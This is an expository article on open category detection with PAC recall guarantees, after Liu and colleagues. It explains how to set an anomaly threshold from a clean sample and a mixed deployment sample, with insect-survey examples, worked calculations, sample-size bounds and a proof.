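# Guaranteed recall on unknown categories from a clean sample and a mixed deployment sample

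## The problem of catching unknown categories

Open category detection is the task of recognising when an item given to a deployed classifier belongs to none of the categories in its training data. The standard example is a survey of freshwater insects. Ecologists identify the insects in stream samples because changes in the species present point to changes in the environment, and a classifier can do much of that work. But real samples also contain species that are not on the classifier's fixed list, and it labels each of those insects as a listed species. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) start from this case in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*. They want the system to raise an alarm for, say, 95% of the insects from unlisted species, with few needless alarms, because a scientist has to examine each one.

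The real system behind this example is BugID, described in *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* by Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues. It photographs larvae under a microscope and sorts them into nine taxa (species or genera) of stonefly from the Pacific Northwest. When every image showed one of the nine, BugID identified 94.5% correctly. The team then added images of ten common invertebrates absent from the training data, roughly one for every 3.5 stonefly images, and had BugID reject any image that seemed unlikely to show a listed taxon. An expert could identify the rejected specimens later. Over three rounds of testing, BugID rejected 807 of the 1,047 images of unlisted animals and misidentified the other 240 as stoneflies. At the same setting, it also rejected about a fifth of the stonefly images. A stricter setting rejected 89.8% of the unlisted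 animals, but also 38.9% of the stoneflies.

Lytle and colleagues could report those percentages because they had added the unlisted animals themselves and knew which images showed them. An ecologist with a fresh sample from a stream has no such labels, so she can make the rejection rule stricter or looser but cannot measure what share of the unlisted species it catches. To choose the first of the two settings without using the ten added invertebrates, the team treated each stonefly taxon in turn as the unknown one and averaged the nine resulting thresholds. This is a reasonable substitute only to the extent that the unlisted animals in a stream resemble a left-out stonefly.

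Newer image models have not removed the difficulty. According to *CUBE* (2026), which presents a method for recognising insect species, deployed systems are still given images of species absent from their training data, and these often share wing shapes, textures and colours with known species. Researchers have also built test datasets for this problem. *TerraIncognita* (2025) describes one, Open-Insects, which includes species that science has probably not yet described.

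### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Items from the known categories are called *nominal*, and items from categories absent from the training data are called *aliens*. An anomaly detector gives each item an *anomaly score*, which is higher for items that are less like the nominal data. The user chooses a threshold, τ, and the system raises an alarm for every item that scores above it.

Liu and colleagues use the Isolation Forest detector in most of their experiments. It builds many trees, each of which splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features until every item is separated from the others. Unusual items tend to need fewer splits, so an item with a short average path through the trees gets a high score.

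Two rates describe how well a threshold works. *Recall*, or the alien detection rate, is the share of aliens that raise an alarm. The *false positive rate* is the share of nominal items that raise one. The table below gives invented scores for 25 insects, 20 nominal and five alien.

| Score | Nominals with this score | Aliens with this score | F0 | Fa | Fm | Recall if τ is here | False positive rate if τ is here |
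|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

The columns F0, Fa and Fm are *cumulative distribution functions*, or CDFs. A CDF gives, for each score, the share of items that score at or below it. F0 is the CDF of the nominals, Fa that of the aliens and Fm that of all the insects. At a score of 0.4, for instance, F0 is 0.70 because 14 of the 20 nominals score 0.4 or less, and Fa is 0.20 because one of the five aliens does. With the threshold at 0.4, the other four aliens and six nominals raise alarms, so recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 30%. At any threshold τ, recall is 1 − Fa(τ) and the false positive rate is 1 − F0(τ).

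The q *quantile* is the score at which a CDF reaches q, so the 0.2 quantile of the alien scores in the table is 0.4. A user who is willing to miss a share q of the aliens should therefore set the threshold at the q quantile of Fa, the CDF of the alien scores. Any lower threshold would catch more aliens than she asked for and add false alarms. However, nobody has a labelled set of aliens from which to compute Fa.

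### What a clean sample leaves open

Labelled specimens of the known species are usually available. A *clean sample* contains only nominal items, so a user can use it to estimate F0 and choose any false positive rate. For a rate of 10% in the example, she sets the threshold at the 0.9 quantile of the nominal scores, which is 0.5.

At that threshold, recall in the table is 60%. Now suppose a second stream has the same nominal species but different aliens, all scoring 0.5 or less. Recall there is zero. In a third stream, every alien scores 0.7, and recall is 100%. The clean sample and the threshold the user computes from it are the same in all three cases. More clean specimens would improve her estimate of F0 but would not help her determine which of the three streams she has.

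Most earlier work nonetheless controlled only the false positive rate. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, the longer journal version of the 2018 paper, argue that missed aliens matter much more than false alarms where safety is at stake. In the insect survey, a false alarm sends a specimen to a scientist, who takes a few minutes to recognise a known species and return it to the count. A missed alien raises no alarm, so nobody looks at it and it enters the data under the wrong name.

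This reasoning assumes that somebody checks the alarms and that the checks take little effort. False positives create safety risks of their own when an alarm halts a machine, or when there are so many alarms that people stop reading them. High recall alone is also worth little, since a system that raises an alarm for every specimen catches every alien but saves no work. The useful aim is the lowest false positive rate among thresholds that reach the chosen recall.

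### The two samples and the mixture equation

To say anything about recall, the user needs data in which aliens occur. Liu and colleagues add a second sample, collected where the classifier will work, and nobody has to label it. Their setting has these parts:

- D0 is the distribution of nominal items. The clean sample S0 consists of k independent draws from it.
- Da is the distribution of aliens. It can cover many unknown species at once, in fixed proportions.
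- Dm is the deployment mixture. An item from Dm is an alien, drawn from Da, with probability α, and otherwise a nominal item drawn from D0. The number α is the *alien fraction*.
- The *mixed sample* Sm consists of n independent draws from Dm, without labels, and is independent of the clean sample.

The anomaly detector learns from the clean sample and then scores the items in both. Because every item in the mixture is either nominal or alien, the three CDFs of the scores obey one equation:

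Fm(x) = (1 − α)F0(x) + αFa(x)

In the table, α is 5/25, or 0.2. At a score of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60, which matches the 15 of 25 insects that score 0.4 or less. The user can estimate F0 from the clean sample and Fm from the mixed one. If she also knows α, the only unknown is Fa, the distribution of alien scores. The algorithm solves for Fa without identifying which specimens are aliens, then reads the threshold from it.

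Having to know α is a significant requirement. Liu and colleagues expect that scientists can often estimate it from experience, from earlier data or by inspecting part of the mixed sample, and they show that an upper bound is enough if the detector meets a mild condition.

The equation also assumes that the nominal part of the mixed sample follows the same distribution D0 as the clean sample, and that later aliens come from the same distribution Da as the aliens in the mixed sample. The frequency of aliens can change. If unlisted species become twice as common next spring, recall stays the same, provided they are the same species in the same proportions relative to one another. If different species arrive, recall may change, because the threshold was based on the scores of the earlier species. Liu and colleagues consider a fixed Da appropriate for the insect survey but not where an adversary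 chooses the inputs.

### What a PAC guarantee is

The clean and mixed samples are both random, so a threshold computed from them is random too. An unlucky mixed sample might contain only conspicuous aliens, which would make the threshold too high to catch the ordinary aliens that arrive later. No method can rule this out with finite data, but a method can offer a *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *guarantee*, which keeps the error within a stated limit with a stated probability. Here the error is the miss rate, the share of aliens that raise no alarm. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draws of both samples, the miss rate is at most η, so recall is at least 1 − η.

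One of the two numbers limits the chance of drawing samples that give a bad threshold, and the other limits the share of aliens that a good threshold misses. If 100 laboratories each drew their own pair of samples from the same stream and computed their own thresholds, with δ and η both set to 0.05, on average at least 95 of them would get a threshold that catches 95% or more of the aliens. The others would catch fewer, and the guarantee sets no minimum for them. It also gives a laboratory no way to tell which group it is in.

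Recall is a share of the whole alien distribution, not of any one tray of specimens. A threshold with exactly 95% recall will miss at least one alien in about 64% of batches that contain 20. This hardly matters for a survey, because a few misnamed insects barely change the counts. But where a single missed alien could do serious harm, 95% recall may be far too low, however small δ is.

The algorithm aims for a miss rate q slightly below the limit η. The difference, ε = η − q, allows for error in estimating the CDFs from finite samples.

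When α is known, the guarantee holds even for a bad detector, but a bad detector raises more false alarms. If a detector scored aliens and nominals alike, Fa and F0 would be the same function, and a threshold that caught 95% of the aliens would also flag 95% of the nominals. The guarantee would still hold, but the scientist would have to examine nearly every insect in the sample by hand.

### From limits on false alarms to guarantees on recall

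The use of two samples predates the guarantee on recall. In the 2000s, novelty detection methods usually estimated from clean data where nominal items are common and declared everything outside that region novel. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, pointed out that this rule is the best one only if novel items are spread evenly, and that it can do arbitrarily badly when they overlap heavily with nominal items. They added an unlabelled sample that might contain novel items. They observed that a single novel item in a region full of nominal items looks nominal, but many novel items there make the mixed sample denser than the clean one, and a method that compares the two samples can detect the difference.

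*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) develops the approach at length. It uses the mixture model above, but with π denoting the alien fraction and α the permitted false positive rate. In both papers, the user sets a limit on false positives, and the method trains a classifier to distinguish the clean sample from the mixed one in order to find the rule with the fewest misses under that limit. The user doesn't need to know the alien fraction, which is a considerable advantage. But the resulting recall is only close to the best attainable under the limit, which might be 90% or 20%.

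Other lines of research did not guarantee recall either. Classifiers that abstain when unsure, which researchers have studied since 1970, measure uncertainty only among the known categories, and it is easy to construct cases in which they confidently assign an alien to one of those categories. In the 2010s researchers adapted support vector machines and deep neural networks to reject unknown classes. Liu and colleagues reviewed this work and found that none of the methods let a user control the alien detection rate directly, and that published evaluations seldom measured it. Sanderson and Scott came closer in theory in 2014, showing that, under certain conditions, the error of a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible value as data accumulate. But Liu and colleagues note that this result gave no explicit guarantee for a finite sample.

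In the 2018 paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, the user instead fixes the recall, and the false positive rate depends on the detector. The user must also supply the alien fraction or an upper bound on it, which Blanchard, Lee and Scott had not required. Liu and colleagues describe the result as the first guarantee of its kind under similarly general conditions. The 2022 version, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, adds a calculation of how best to divide a fixed amount of data between the clean and mixed samples. It also compares nine ways of estimating the alien fraction from the data, for users who don't have a bound.

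## How the threshold is computed from the two samples

Rearranging the mixture equation gives the distribution of alien scores in terms of the two distributions that the user can estimate:

Fa(x) = (Fm(x) − (1 − α)F0(x)) / α

For example, suppose a stream sample holds 900 nominals and 100 aliens, so α is 0.10. Suppose also that 880 of these 1,000 insects score x or less, as do 97% of the nominals in the clean sample. Since 97% of 900 is 873, the other seven of the 880 must be aliens, so 7% of the aliens score x or less.

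### The steps of the algorithm

The formula requires the exact F0 and Fm, and the user has only samples. Liu and colleagues therefore replace each function with its *empirical CDF*, the share of the sampled items that score x or less. A hat marks an estimate: F̂0 comes from the clean sample and F̂m from the mixed one. Their procedure, Algorithm 1, has four steps:

1. Score all k items in the clean sample and all n items in the mixed sample.
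2. Compute F̂0 from the clean scores and F̂m from the mixed scores.
3. At every observed score x, compute F̂a(x) = (F̂m(x) − (1 − α)F̂0(x)) / α.
4. Output the largest observed score u for which F̂a(u) ≤ q. This is the threshold.

The first step needs care because the detector is trained on the clean sample but not on the mixed one. A nominal insect in the clean sample could therefore score differently from an equally ordinary insect in the mixed sample, and F̂0 would no longer describe the nominals in the mixture. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues build each tree of the Isolation Forest from a random 20% of the clean items and score each clean item only with the trees built without it. If the clean sample covers several known categories, they build a separate forest for each one and give every item the lowest of its scores, so an insect scores high only if it looks unusual for every known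 species.

Many scores usually satisfy the condition in the fourth step, and any of them would be low enough for the recall guarantee. If F̂a is within ε of the true Fa at every score, then the true miss rate is at most q + ε wherever F̂a is at most q. Liu and colleagues take the largest such score because raising the threshold can only reduce the number of false alarms.

Choosing the last score at which F̂a is at most q is riskier when the samples are too small to keep ε small. The estimate is often too low at that score, and the threshold then misses more aliens than the user intended.

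### A worked example

Let α be 0.10 and q be 0.05, so the user is aiming for 95% recall. At the score in the insect count, F̂m is 0.88 and F̂0 is 0.97:

F̂a = (0.88 − 0.90 × 0.97) / 0.10 = (0.88 − 0.873) / 0.10 = 0.07

A threshold here would miss an estimated 7% of the aliens, which is too many. At a slightly lower score, F̂m is 0.872 and F̂0 is 0.965:

F̂a = (0.872 − 0.90 × 0.965) / 0.10 = (0.872 − 0.8685) / 0.10 = 0.035

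This score is acceptable, but a somewhat higher one may be too. If F̂a stays above 0.05 from the first score upwards, the threshold is the highest observed score between the two where F̂a is 0.05 or less.

F̂0 is between 0.965 and 0.97 in this range, so the false positive rate is between 3% and 3.5%. With the threshold at the lower of the two scores, another 1,000 insects from the same stream would trigger about 128 alarms, roughly 96 for aliens and 32 for nominals.

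### How small errors grow

Dividing by α magnifies every error in the two empirical CDFs. If F̂m at the higher score in the example were 0.87 instead of 0.88, F̂a would be −0.03 instead of 0.07. An error of 0.01 in F̂m therefore moves F̂a by 0.01/0.10 = 0.10, which is twice the target miss rate. The same error in F̂0 would move F̂a by 0.09 in the opposite direction. The effect is this large because 0.01 of the mixed sample is ten insects, a number equal to a tenth of all the aliens in it.

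Errors of this size are common, because with 1,000 insects in the mixed sample, the standard error of F̂m near 0.88 is about 0.01. F̂m also tends to have about the same error at neighbouring scores, because nearly the same insects lie below them. If F̂m is 0.01 too low throughout this range, the threshold ends up where the true Fa is about 0.15, and recall is 85% instead of 95%. If F̂m is 0.01 too high, no score in the range qualifies, and the threshold drops much lower, causing many more false alarms.

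A mixed sample of 10,000 would reduce the standard error to about 0.003. But if only 1% of the insects were aliens, the formula would multiply each error in F̂m by 100 instead of 10. This is why the sample size in Liu and colleagues' theorem grows with 1/α².

These errors can also give F̂a a shape that no real CDF has. A CDF never falls as the score rises, and it stays between 0 and 1. F̂a rises by 1/(αn) at each mixed item and falls by (1 − α)/(αk) at each clean item. With 1,000 items in each sample and α at 0.10, it rises by 0.01 or falls by 0.009. Among scores that only nominals get, there are on average nine mixed items for every ten clean ones, so the rises and falls cancel out on average and F̂a fluctuates around zero. A run of clean items can easily take it below zero. Near the top of the scale, F̂a can exceed 1 if fewer mixed items score above x than we would expect from the nominals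 alone, based on the clean sample.

### A repair that did not help

Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, study the same subtraction where the nominal distribution is already known. One of their examples is a survey of a distant galaxy that also picks up foreground stars from the Milky Way. When α is known, the raw estimate approaches the true distribution as the sample grows, but at any given sample size it may not be a CDF. They apply the standard remedy, which is to replace the estimate with the CDF closest to it in squared error over the sampled scores.

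To produce this CDF, *isotonic regression* finds the closest sequence of values that never falls, and *clipping* then changes negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The usual method for isotonic regression is to find a value lower than the one before it, replace both with their average, and keep merging neighbours until no value is lower than the one before it. The table below applies the repair to invented figures from a different pair of samples, again with α = 0.10. For simplicity, it has only seven scores, all with equal weight.

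| Score | F̂m | F̂0 | F̂a | After isotonic regression | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.448 | 0.50 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.642 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.780 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.55 | 0.858 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.922 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

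The last column is a proper CDF, but it leads to a much lower threshold. With q at 0.05, the raw estimate puts the threshold at 0.55, and 5% of the clean items score above it. The repaired estimate puts the threshold at 0.40, and half of the clean items score above it.

The repair can lower the threshold but never raise it. Isotonic regression reduces a value only by averaging it with smaller values at higher scores. All the values at scores above the raw threshold exceed q, so their averages do too. Clipping doesn't change the threshold because it never moves a value across q. Recall and the false positive rate can therefore only stay the same or rise.

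Liu and colleagues compared the raw and repaired estimates on artificial data and found that the repair did not improve the algorithm. These are their average results with 10,000 items in each sample and a target recall of 95%:

| α | Recall, raw | Recall, repaired | False positive rate, raw | False positive rate, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.8% | 98.1% | 5.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 97.2% | 2.4% | 31.4% |
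| 0.10 | 95.1% | 96.4% | 2.7% | 19.2% |
| 0.20 | 94.9% | 95.2% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.50 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

When α is 0.01, the raw estimate misses the target by about three percentage points and the repaired one exceeds it. But the repair also raises the false positive rate from 5.4% to 49.5%. Higher recall alone does not explain this increase, since a threshold set from the true distribution of alien scores would have caught 98% of the aliens in the same simulation with a false positive rate of only 3.7%.

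The seven-score example illustrates the likely explanation. With α at 0.01 and 10,000 items in each sample, chance differences between the samples typically shift F̂a by about 0.7 in the middle of the nominal scores, where the true Fa is close to zero. An upward shift creates a false hump, which isotonic regression averages with the lower, more accurate values that follow. The repaired curve then passes q in the middle of the nominals. The hump does not affect the raw rule because that rule uses the last score at which F̂a is low enough, and both empirical CDFs have small errors near the top of the scale.

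The repair also minimises the squared error over all the sampled scores, most of which come from nominals when aliens are rare, whereas the threshold depends only on where the curve passes q.

The result does not depend on the Isolation Forest. In the supplement to their 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with LODA, a detector that scores items using many random projections of the data. With α at 0.01 and 10,000 items in each sample, the repair raised recall from 94.3% to 98.7% and the false positive rate from 5.9% to 41.3%. On Shuttle, a standard benchmark dataset, the repair raised LODA's recall from 93.7% to 95.7% and its false positive rate from 9.5% to 32.6% with α at 0.10. With α at 0.40, it changed neither figure.

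A user who needs more recall could keep the raw estimate and choose a smaller q. This causes far fewer false alarms, but it may not raise recall enough. In the Isolation Forest simulation with α at 0.01, lowering q from 0.05 to 0.02 raised average recall only from 91.8% to 93.2%, and the false positive rate from 5.4% to 6.5%. When aliens are rare, users need larger samples, which neither adjustment can replace.

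### What the detector contributes

A detector that separates aliens from nominals poorly raises more false alarms, but the recall guarantee still holds because the subtraction is valid for any rule that gives each item a numerical score. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them changes the threshold but not which items are above it.

In the extreme case, the detector ignores the insect and returns a random number between 0 and 1, so F0(x), Fa(x) and Fm(x) all equal x. With α at 0.10, the subtraction gives (x − 0.9x)/0.1 = x, which is the correct distribution of alien scores, and with q at 0.05 the threshold is about 0.05. Out of 1,000 insects, about 950 would raise alarms, including 95 of the 100 aliens. The worked example found about as many aliens with only 128 alarms. The extra alarms are not an error in the algorithm, since no threshold on random scores can achieve the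 same recall with fewer.

Results on real data come close to both extremes. Liu and colleagues ran the Isolation Forest on Shuttle with q at 0.05 and α between 0.10 and 0.40. Recall was about 95%, and the false positive rate was at most 0.2%. On the Covertype benchmark, recall was between 92% and 95%, but the false positive rate was between 79% and 85%. Random scores would have given a false positive rate equal to the recall, so the Isolation Forest did only a little better than chance there.

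A user can discover such a problem before deployment, because 1 − F̂0 at the threshold estimates the false positive rate. She can then look for a better source of scores. For Covertype, Liu and colleagues found that classifiers trained to distinguish the clean sample from the mixed one gave better scores than the Isolation Forest.

Sampling error can reduce recall even when the detector is perfect. Suppose every alien scores higher than every nominal, α is 0.10, and a mixed sample of 1,000 happens to contain 110 aliens instead of the expected 100. At the highest nominal score, F̂0 is 1 and F̂m is 0.89, so F̂a is (0.89 − 0.90)/0.10 = −0.10. Each alien above that point adds 0.01, so F̂a reaches 0.05 at the fifteenth. The threshold therefore misses 15 of the 110 aliens, giving a recall of about 86% with no false alarms. A larger mixed sample would bring recall closer to 95%.

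## What the guarantee promises and how many samples it needs

Liu and colleagues calculate how large the samples must be to keep this kind of error within a chosen limit. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the clean and mixed samples each contain n items. The user gives the algorithm a target miss rate q, and chooses an allowance ε for sampling error and a probability δ that the guarantee fails. If

n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

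then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's threshold catches at least a share 1 − η of future aliens, where η = q + ε.

Reducing δ fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001, doesn't quite double n, while halving ε quadruples it. The last factor is 9 if half of the deployment mixture is alien, 361 if a tenth is, and 39,601 if a hundredth is. The formula doesn't include the detector's quality, the number of known categories or the number of measured features, because the proof uses only a single score per item.

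### The proof

The estimate F̂a combines two empirical CDFs, so its error is a combination of theirs. At any score, let da, dm and d0 be the amounts by which F̂a, F̂m and F̂0 exceed the true CDFs. Then

da = (dm − (1 − α)d0) / α

Let Em be the largest gap between F̂m and Fm at any score, and E0 the largest gap between F̂0 and F0. The error in F̂a is then at most Em/α + (1 − α)E0/α at every score.

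Liu and colleagues give both gaps the same limit, t = αε/(2 − α). If neither gap exceeds t, the error in F̂a is at most (t + (1 − α)t)/α, which equals ε. With α at 0.10 and ε at 0.05, t is 0.0026, so each empirical CDF must be accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point at every score.

The probability of such accuracy comes from a classical inequality. In 1956 Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed that large gaps between an empirical CDF and the true one become exponentially rare as the sample grows, but they left a constant in their bound unspecified. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, found its best possible value. For n independent draws, his result is

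P(largest gap > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Le Boudec (2026), in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality*, gives a recent proof.

The two samples are independent, so if each stays within its limit with probability at least √(1 − δ), both do with probability at least 1 − δ. Each sample may therefore exceed its limit with probability up to 1 − √(1 − δ), which is about 0.025 when δ is 0.05. Setting Massart's bound equal to 1 − √(1 − δ) and solving for n gives the formula in the theorem.

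When F̂a is within ε of Fa everywhere, the miss rate at threshold τ satisfies Fa(τ) ≤ F̂a(τ) + ε ≤ q + ε = η, so recall is at least 1 − η.

This last step needs a bound on the error that holds for all scores at once, because the algorithm chooses τ after seeing the data. It takes the highest score at which the estimate is low enough, so it tends to pick a score where the estimate is too low. Massart's inequality covers all scores and has the same right-hand side as Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for a single score chosen in advance, so the wider coverage doesn't loosen the bound. A user may therefore look at the whole curve F̂a before choosing q. With probability 1 − δ, the true miss rate is at most F̂a + ε at every threshold simultaneously.

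### What the proof assumes

The proof has five premises:

- The items in each sample are independent draws, from D0 for the clean sample and from Dm for the mixed one.
- The two samples are independent of each other.
- The detector does not depend on the items it scores.
- The CDFs F0 and Fa are continuous.
- The user knows α.

A stream survey can easily violate the first premise. Insects from one net tend to come from the same patch of stream bed, so 10,000 insects from 20 nets carry less information than 10,000 independent draws. The formula uses only the number of insects, so its guarantee would be too strong. The user must also fix n without looking at the results. If she keeps adding specimens until the threshold looks convenient, Massart's inequality no longer applies as stated. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) constructs bands that remain valid however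 long the user keeps sampling.

Independence between the two samples hardly affects the required sample size n. Without it, the user can allow each sample a failure probability of δ/2, because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the two probabilities. With δ at 0.05, this raises n by only 0.3%.

Continuity matters even less, because Massart's inequality also holds for CDFs with jumps and no other step of the proof needs continuity. The proof therefore allows for the jumps in an Isolation Forest's score distributions, which occur because the forest gives the same score to all items that end up in the same leaves of its trees.

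The premise that the detector is fixed is more of a problem. With a fixed detector, the scores of new insects are independent draws from one distribution, as the inequality requires. But in the Isolation Forest that Liu and colleagues use, every clean item helps to build trees that score other clean items, so the clean scores are not independent. Each clean item is also scored by only about 80% of the trees, while a mixed item is scored by all of them. With 1,000 trees the difference is probably small, but the theorem does not strictly cover the procedure in the experiments. A user who wants the guarantee to hold exactly can train the detector on one part of the clean data and compute F̂0 from the rest. If she instead scores items with a classifier trained to distinguish clean items from mixed ones, she has to hold back part of each sample.

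Unlike sampling error, an error in α biases the subtraction by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. However, an upper bound on α is enough if the detector is *admissible*, meaning that F0(x) ≥ Fm(x) at every score x.

### How many items the theorem requires

The table gives the sample size for ε = δ = 0.05, the expected number of aliens in the mixed sample, and the ε that a user could guarantee with 10,000 items in each sample.

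| α | n in each sample | Aliens in the mixed sample | ε with 10,000 items in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7,900 | 3,900 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 71,000 | 14,000 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 315,000 | 32,000 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 million | 66,000 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 35 million | 346,000 | no guarantee |

These sample sizes are large for a biological survey. In the BugID tests, about 22% of images showed an unlisted animal. At that alien fraction, the theorem requires about 56,000 images in each sample, but the tests used about 4,700 in total.

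The third column grows about ninetyfold as α falls from 0.50 to 0.01, because the algorithm has to detect the aliens' contribution to F̂m against the random variation of more and more nominals. If only the number of aliens mattered, the column would be constant.

A user can sometimes reduce n by enriching the mixed sample with aliens, since the threshold remains valid when the alien fraction later changes. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.20 reduces the required n by a factor of almost 19. But the enrichment must not favour conspicuous aliens or change the mix of nominal species, and the user has to know the new α. Discarding familiar-looking insects, for instance, would violate the first two conditions.

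### Choosing q

The table describes a guarantee of 90% recall, not 95%, because ε and q are both 0.05 and η is their sum, 0.10. To guarantee 95% recall, the user must set q = 0.05 − ε, so ε must be smaller than 0.05.

A small q makes do with fewer samples but puts the threshold lower, which causes more false alarms. Suppose that nominal scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and alien scores the same distribution shifted up by 3. With α at 0.20, δ at 0.05 and a guaranteed recall of 95%, the user has choices such as these:

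| q | ε | n in each sample | False positive rate at the q quantile of Fa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.040 | 111,000 | 25% |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 283,000 | 15% |
| 0.040 | 0.010 | 1.8 million | 11% |

With unlimited data, q could equal η and the false positive rate would be about 9%. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few hundred thousand items. In other problems, the best choice depends on the shapes of F0 and Fa, which Liu and colleagues suggest estimating from the two samples.

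If n is already fixed, the user solves the formula for ε. The smallest ε she can guarantee is ((2 − α)/α) × √(ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ)))/(2n)), and she subtracts it from η to get q. If the result is negative, as it would be with 10,000 items, α = 0.10 and η = 0.05, the samples are too small for the guarantee she wants. She could still run the algorithm with q = 0.05, but the theorem would then guarantee only 67% recall.

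### A bound on false positives from the same data

The theorem promises nothing about false alarms. A corollary in the 2022 paper adds an upper limit on them. If n satisfies the same formula with δ/2 in place of δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the recall guarantee holds and the false positive rate is at most

1 − F̂0(τ) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

The first part, 1 − F̂0(τ), is the share of clean items that score above the threshold. With α at 0.10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the corollary requires about 366,000 items in each sample instead of 315,000, which makes the square root 0.0024. The user then knows the false positive rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, but recall only to within five points. The false positive rate is more precise because she can measure it directly on clean items, without dividing by α, which would magnify the error.

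Liu and colleagues obtain this result by splitting δ equally between recall and the false positive rate. Their proof of Theorem 1 suggests that the extra items are unnecessary, because the recall guarantee already relies on F̂0 being within αε/(2 − α) of F0 at every score. When this holds, the false positive rate is at most 1 − F̂0(τ) + αε/(2 − α). In the example, the original 315,000 items are therefore enough to bound the false positive rate with a margin of 0.0026, and δ remains 0.05 for the two guarantees together.

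### Dividing a fixed budget

So far the two samples have been equal in size. Suppose instead that the user can afford a total of N items, with n0 in the clean sample and nm in the mixed one. If δ0 and δm are the failure probabilities she allows them, the guaranteed error is

ε = (1/α)√(ln(2/δm)/(2nm)) + ((1 − α)/α)√(ln(2/δ0)/(2n0))

Errors in F̂m have weight 1/α and errors in F̂0 have the slightly smaller weight (1 − α)/α, so the mixed sample should be larger than the clean one. Liu and colleagues minimise ε subject to n0 + nm = N and δ0 + δm = δ. Their Theorem 2 shows that ε is a convex function of nm and δm, so any local minimum that a numerical search finds is the best solution.

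Unless α is large, the best δm is close to δ/2. With δ split equally, the best ratio of mixed to clean items is (1 − α)^(−2/3), and the mixed sample's share of the budget is

nm/N = (1 − α)^(−2/3) / (1 + (1 − α)^(−2/3))

The table shows this share and how much it reduces N compared with two equal samples, for the same ε and the same equal split of δ.

| α | Best share for the mixed sample | Reduction in N |
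|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 26% |

When aliens are rare, using equal numbers of clean and mixed examples is almost as good as the best split. The best split needs substantially fewer examples in total only when most of the deployment mixture is alien, which would be unusual.

This calculation treats all items as equally expensive, but an expert has to identify every clean specimen, while nobody has to label the mixed ones. If a clean item costs c times as much as a mixed one, the same minimisation gives a best ratio of (c/(1 − α))^(2/3) mixed items per clean item. With c at 10 and α at 0.10, that is about five to one. The difference in cost can therefore affect the best ratio far more than the alien fraction does.

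A larger sample of one kind can only partly make up for a smaller sample of the other. Even if the user knew F0 exactly, the same argument would require about 74,000 mixed items at α = 0.10 and ε = δ = 0.05, and this number would still grow with 1/α².

### Is growth with 1/α² necessary?

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues found the theorem's bound fairly loose. Part of the looseness comes from the constants. Recall falls short only if F̂a is too low, so the proof only needs to limit error in that direction. Using the one-sided form of Massart's inequality, which drops the factor 2, reduces n by 16% when δ is 0.05. Massart proved this form for cases where its probability bound is at most ½, and *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) removes the restriction.

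The proof also adds the largest error in one sample to the largest error in the other, as if both always occurred at the same score and pushed F̂a the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, so for two equally variable samples the standard deviation of the combined error is √2 times that of one sample, not twice. This suggests that bounding the combined error directly could roughly halve n when aliens are rare. *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-Sample Case* (Wei and Dudley, 2011) compares two samples directly, but its inequality is for samples from the same distribution, and clean and mixed scores have slightly different distributions.

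Neither refinement changes the growth with 1/α². To see where that comes from, consider the variance of F̂a at one fixed score, a calculation that Liu and colleagues do not make. F̂m is the average of n independent values that are each 1 with probability Fm and otherwise 0, so its variance is Fm(1 − Fm)/n. The variance of F̂0 is F0(1 − F0)/n for the same reason. Since the samples are independent,

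Var(F̂a) = [Fm(1 − Fm) + (1 − α)²F0(1 − F0)] / (nα²)

The denominator contains α², but the numerator may also be small. Let f = 1 − F0 be the false positive rate at this score. The share of mixed items above the score is 1 − Fm = (1 − α)f + α(1 − Fa). Because p(1 − p) is never more than 1 − p, the numerator is at most α + 2f, and therefore

Var(F̂a) ≤ 1/(nα) + 2f/(nα²)

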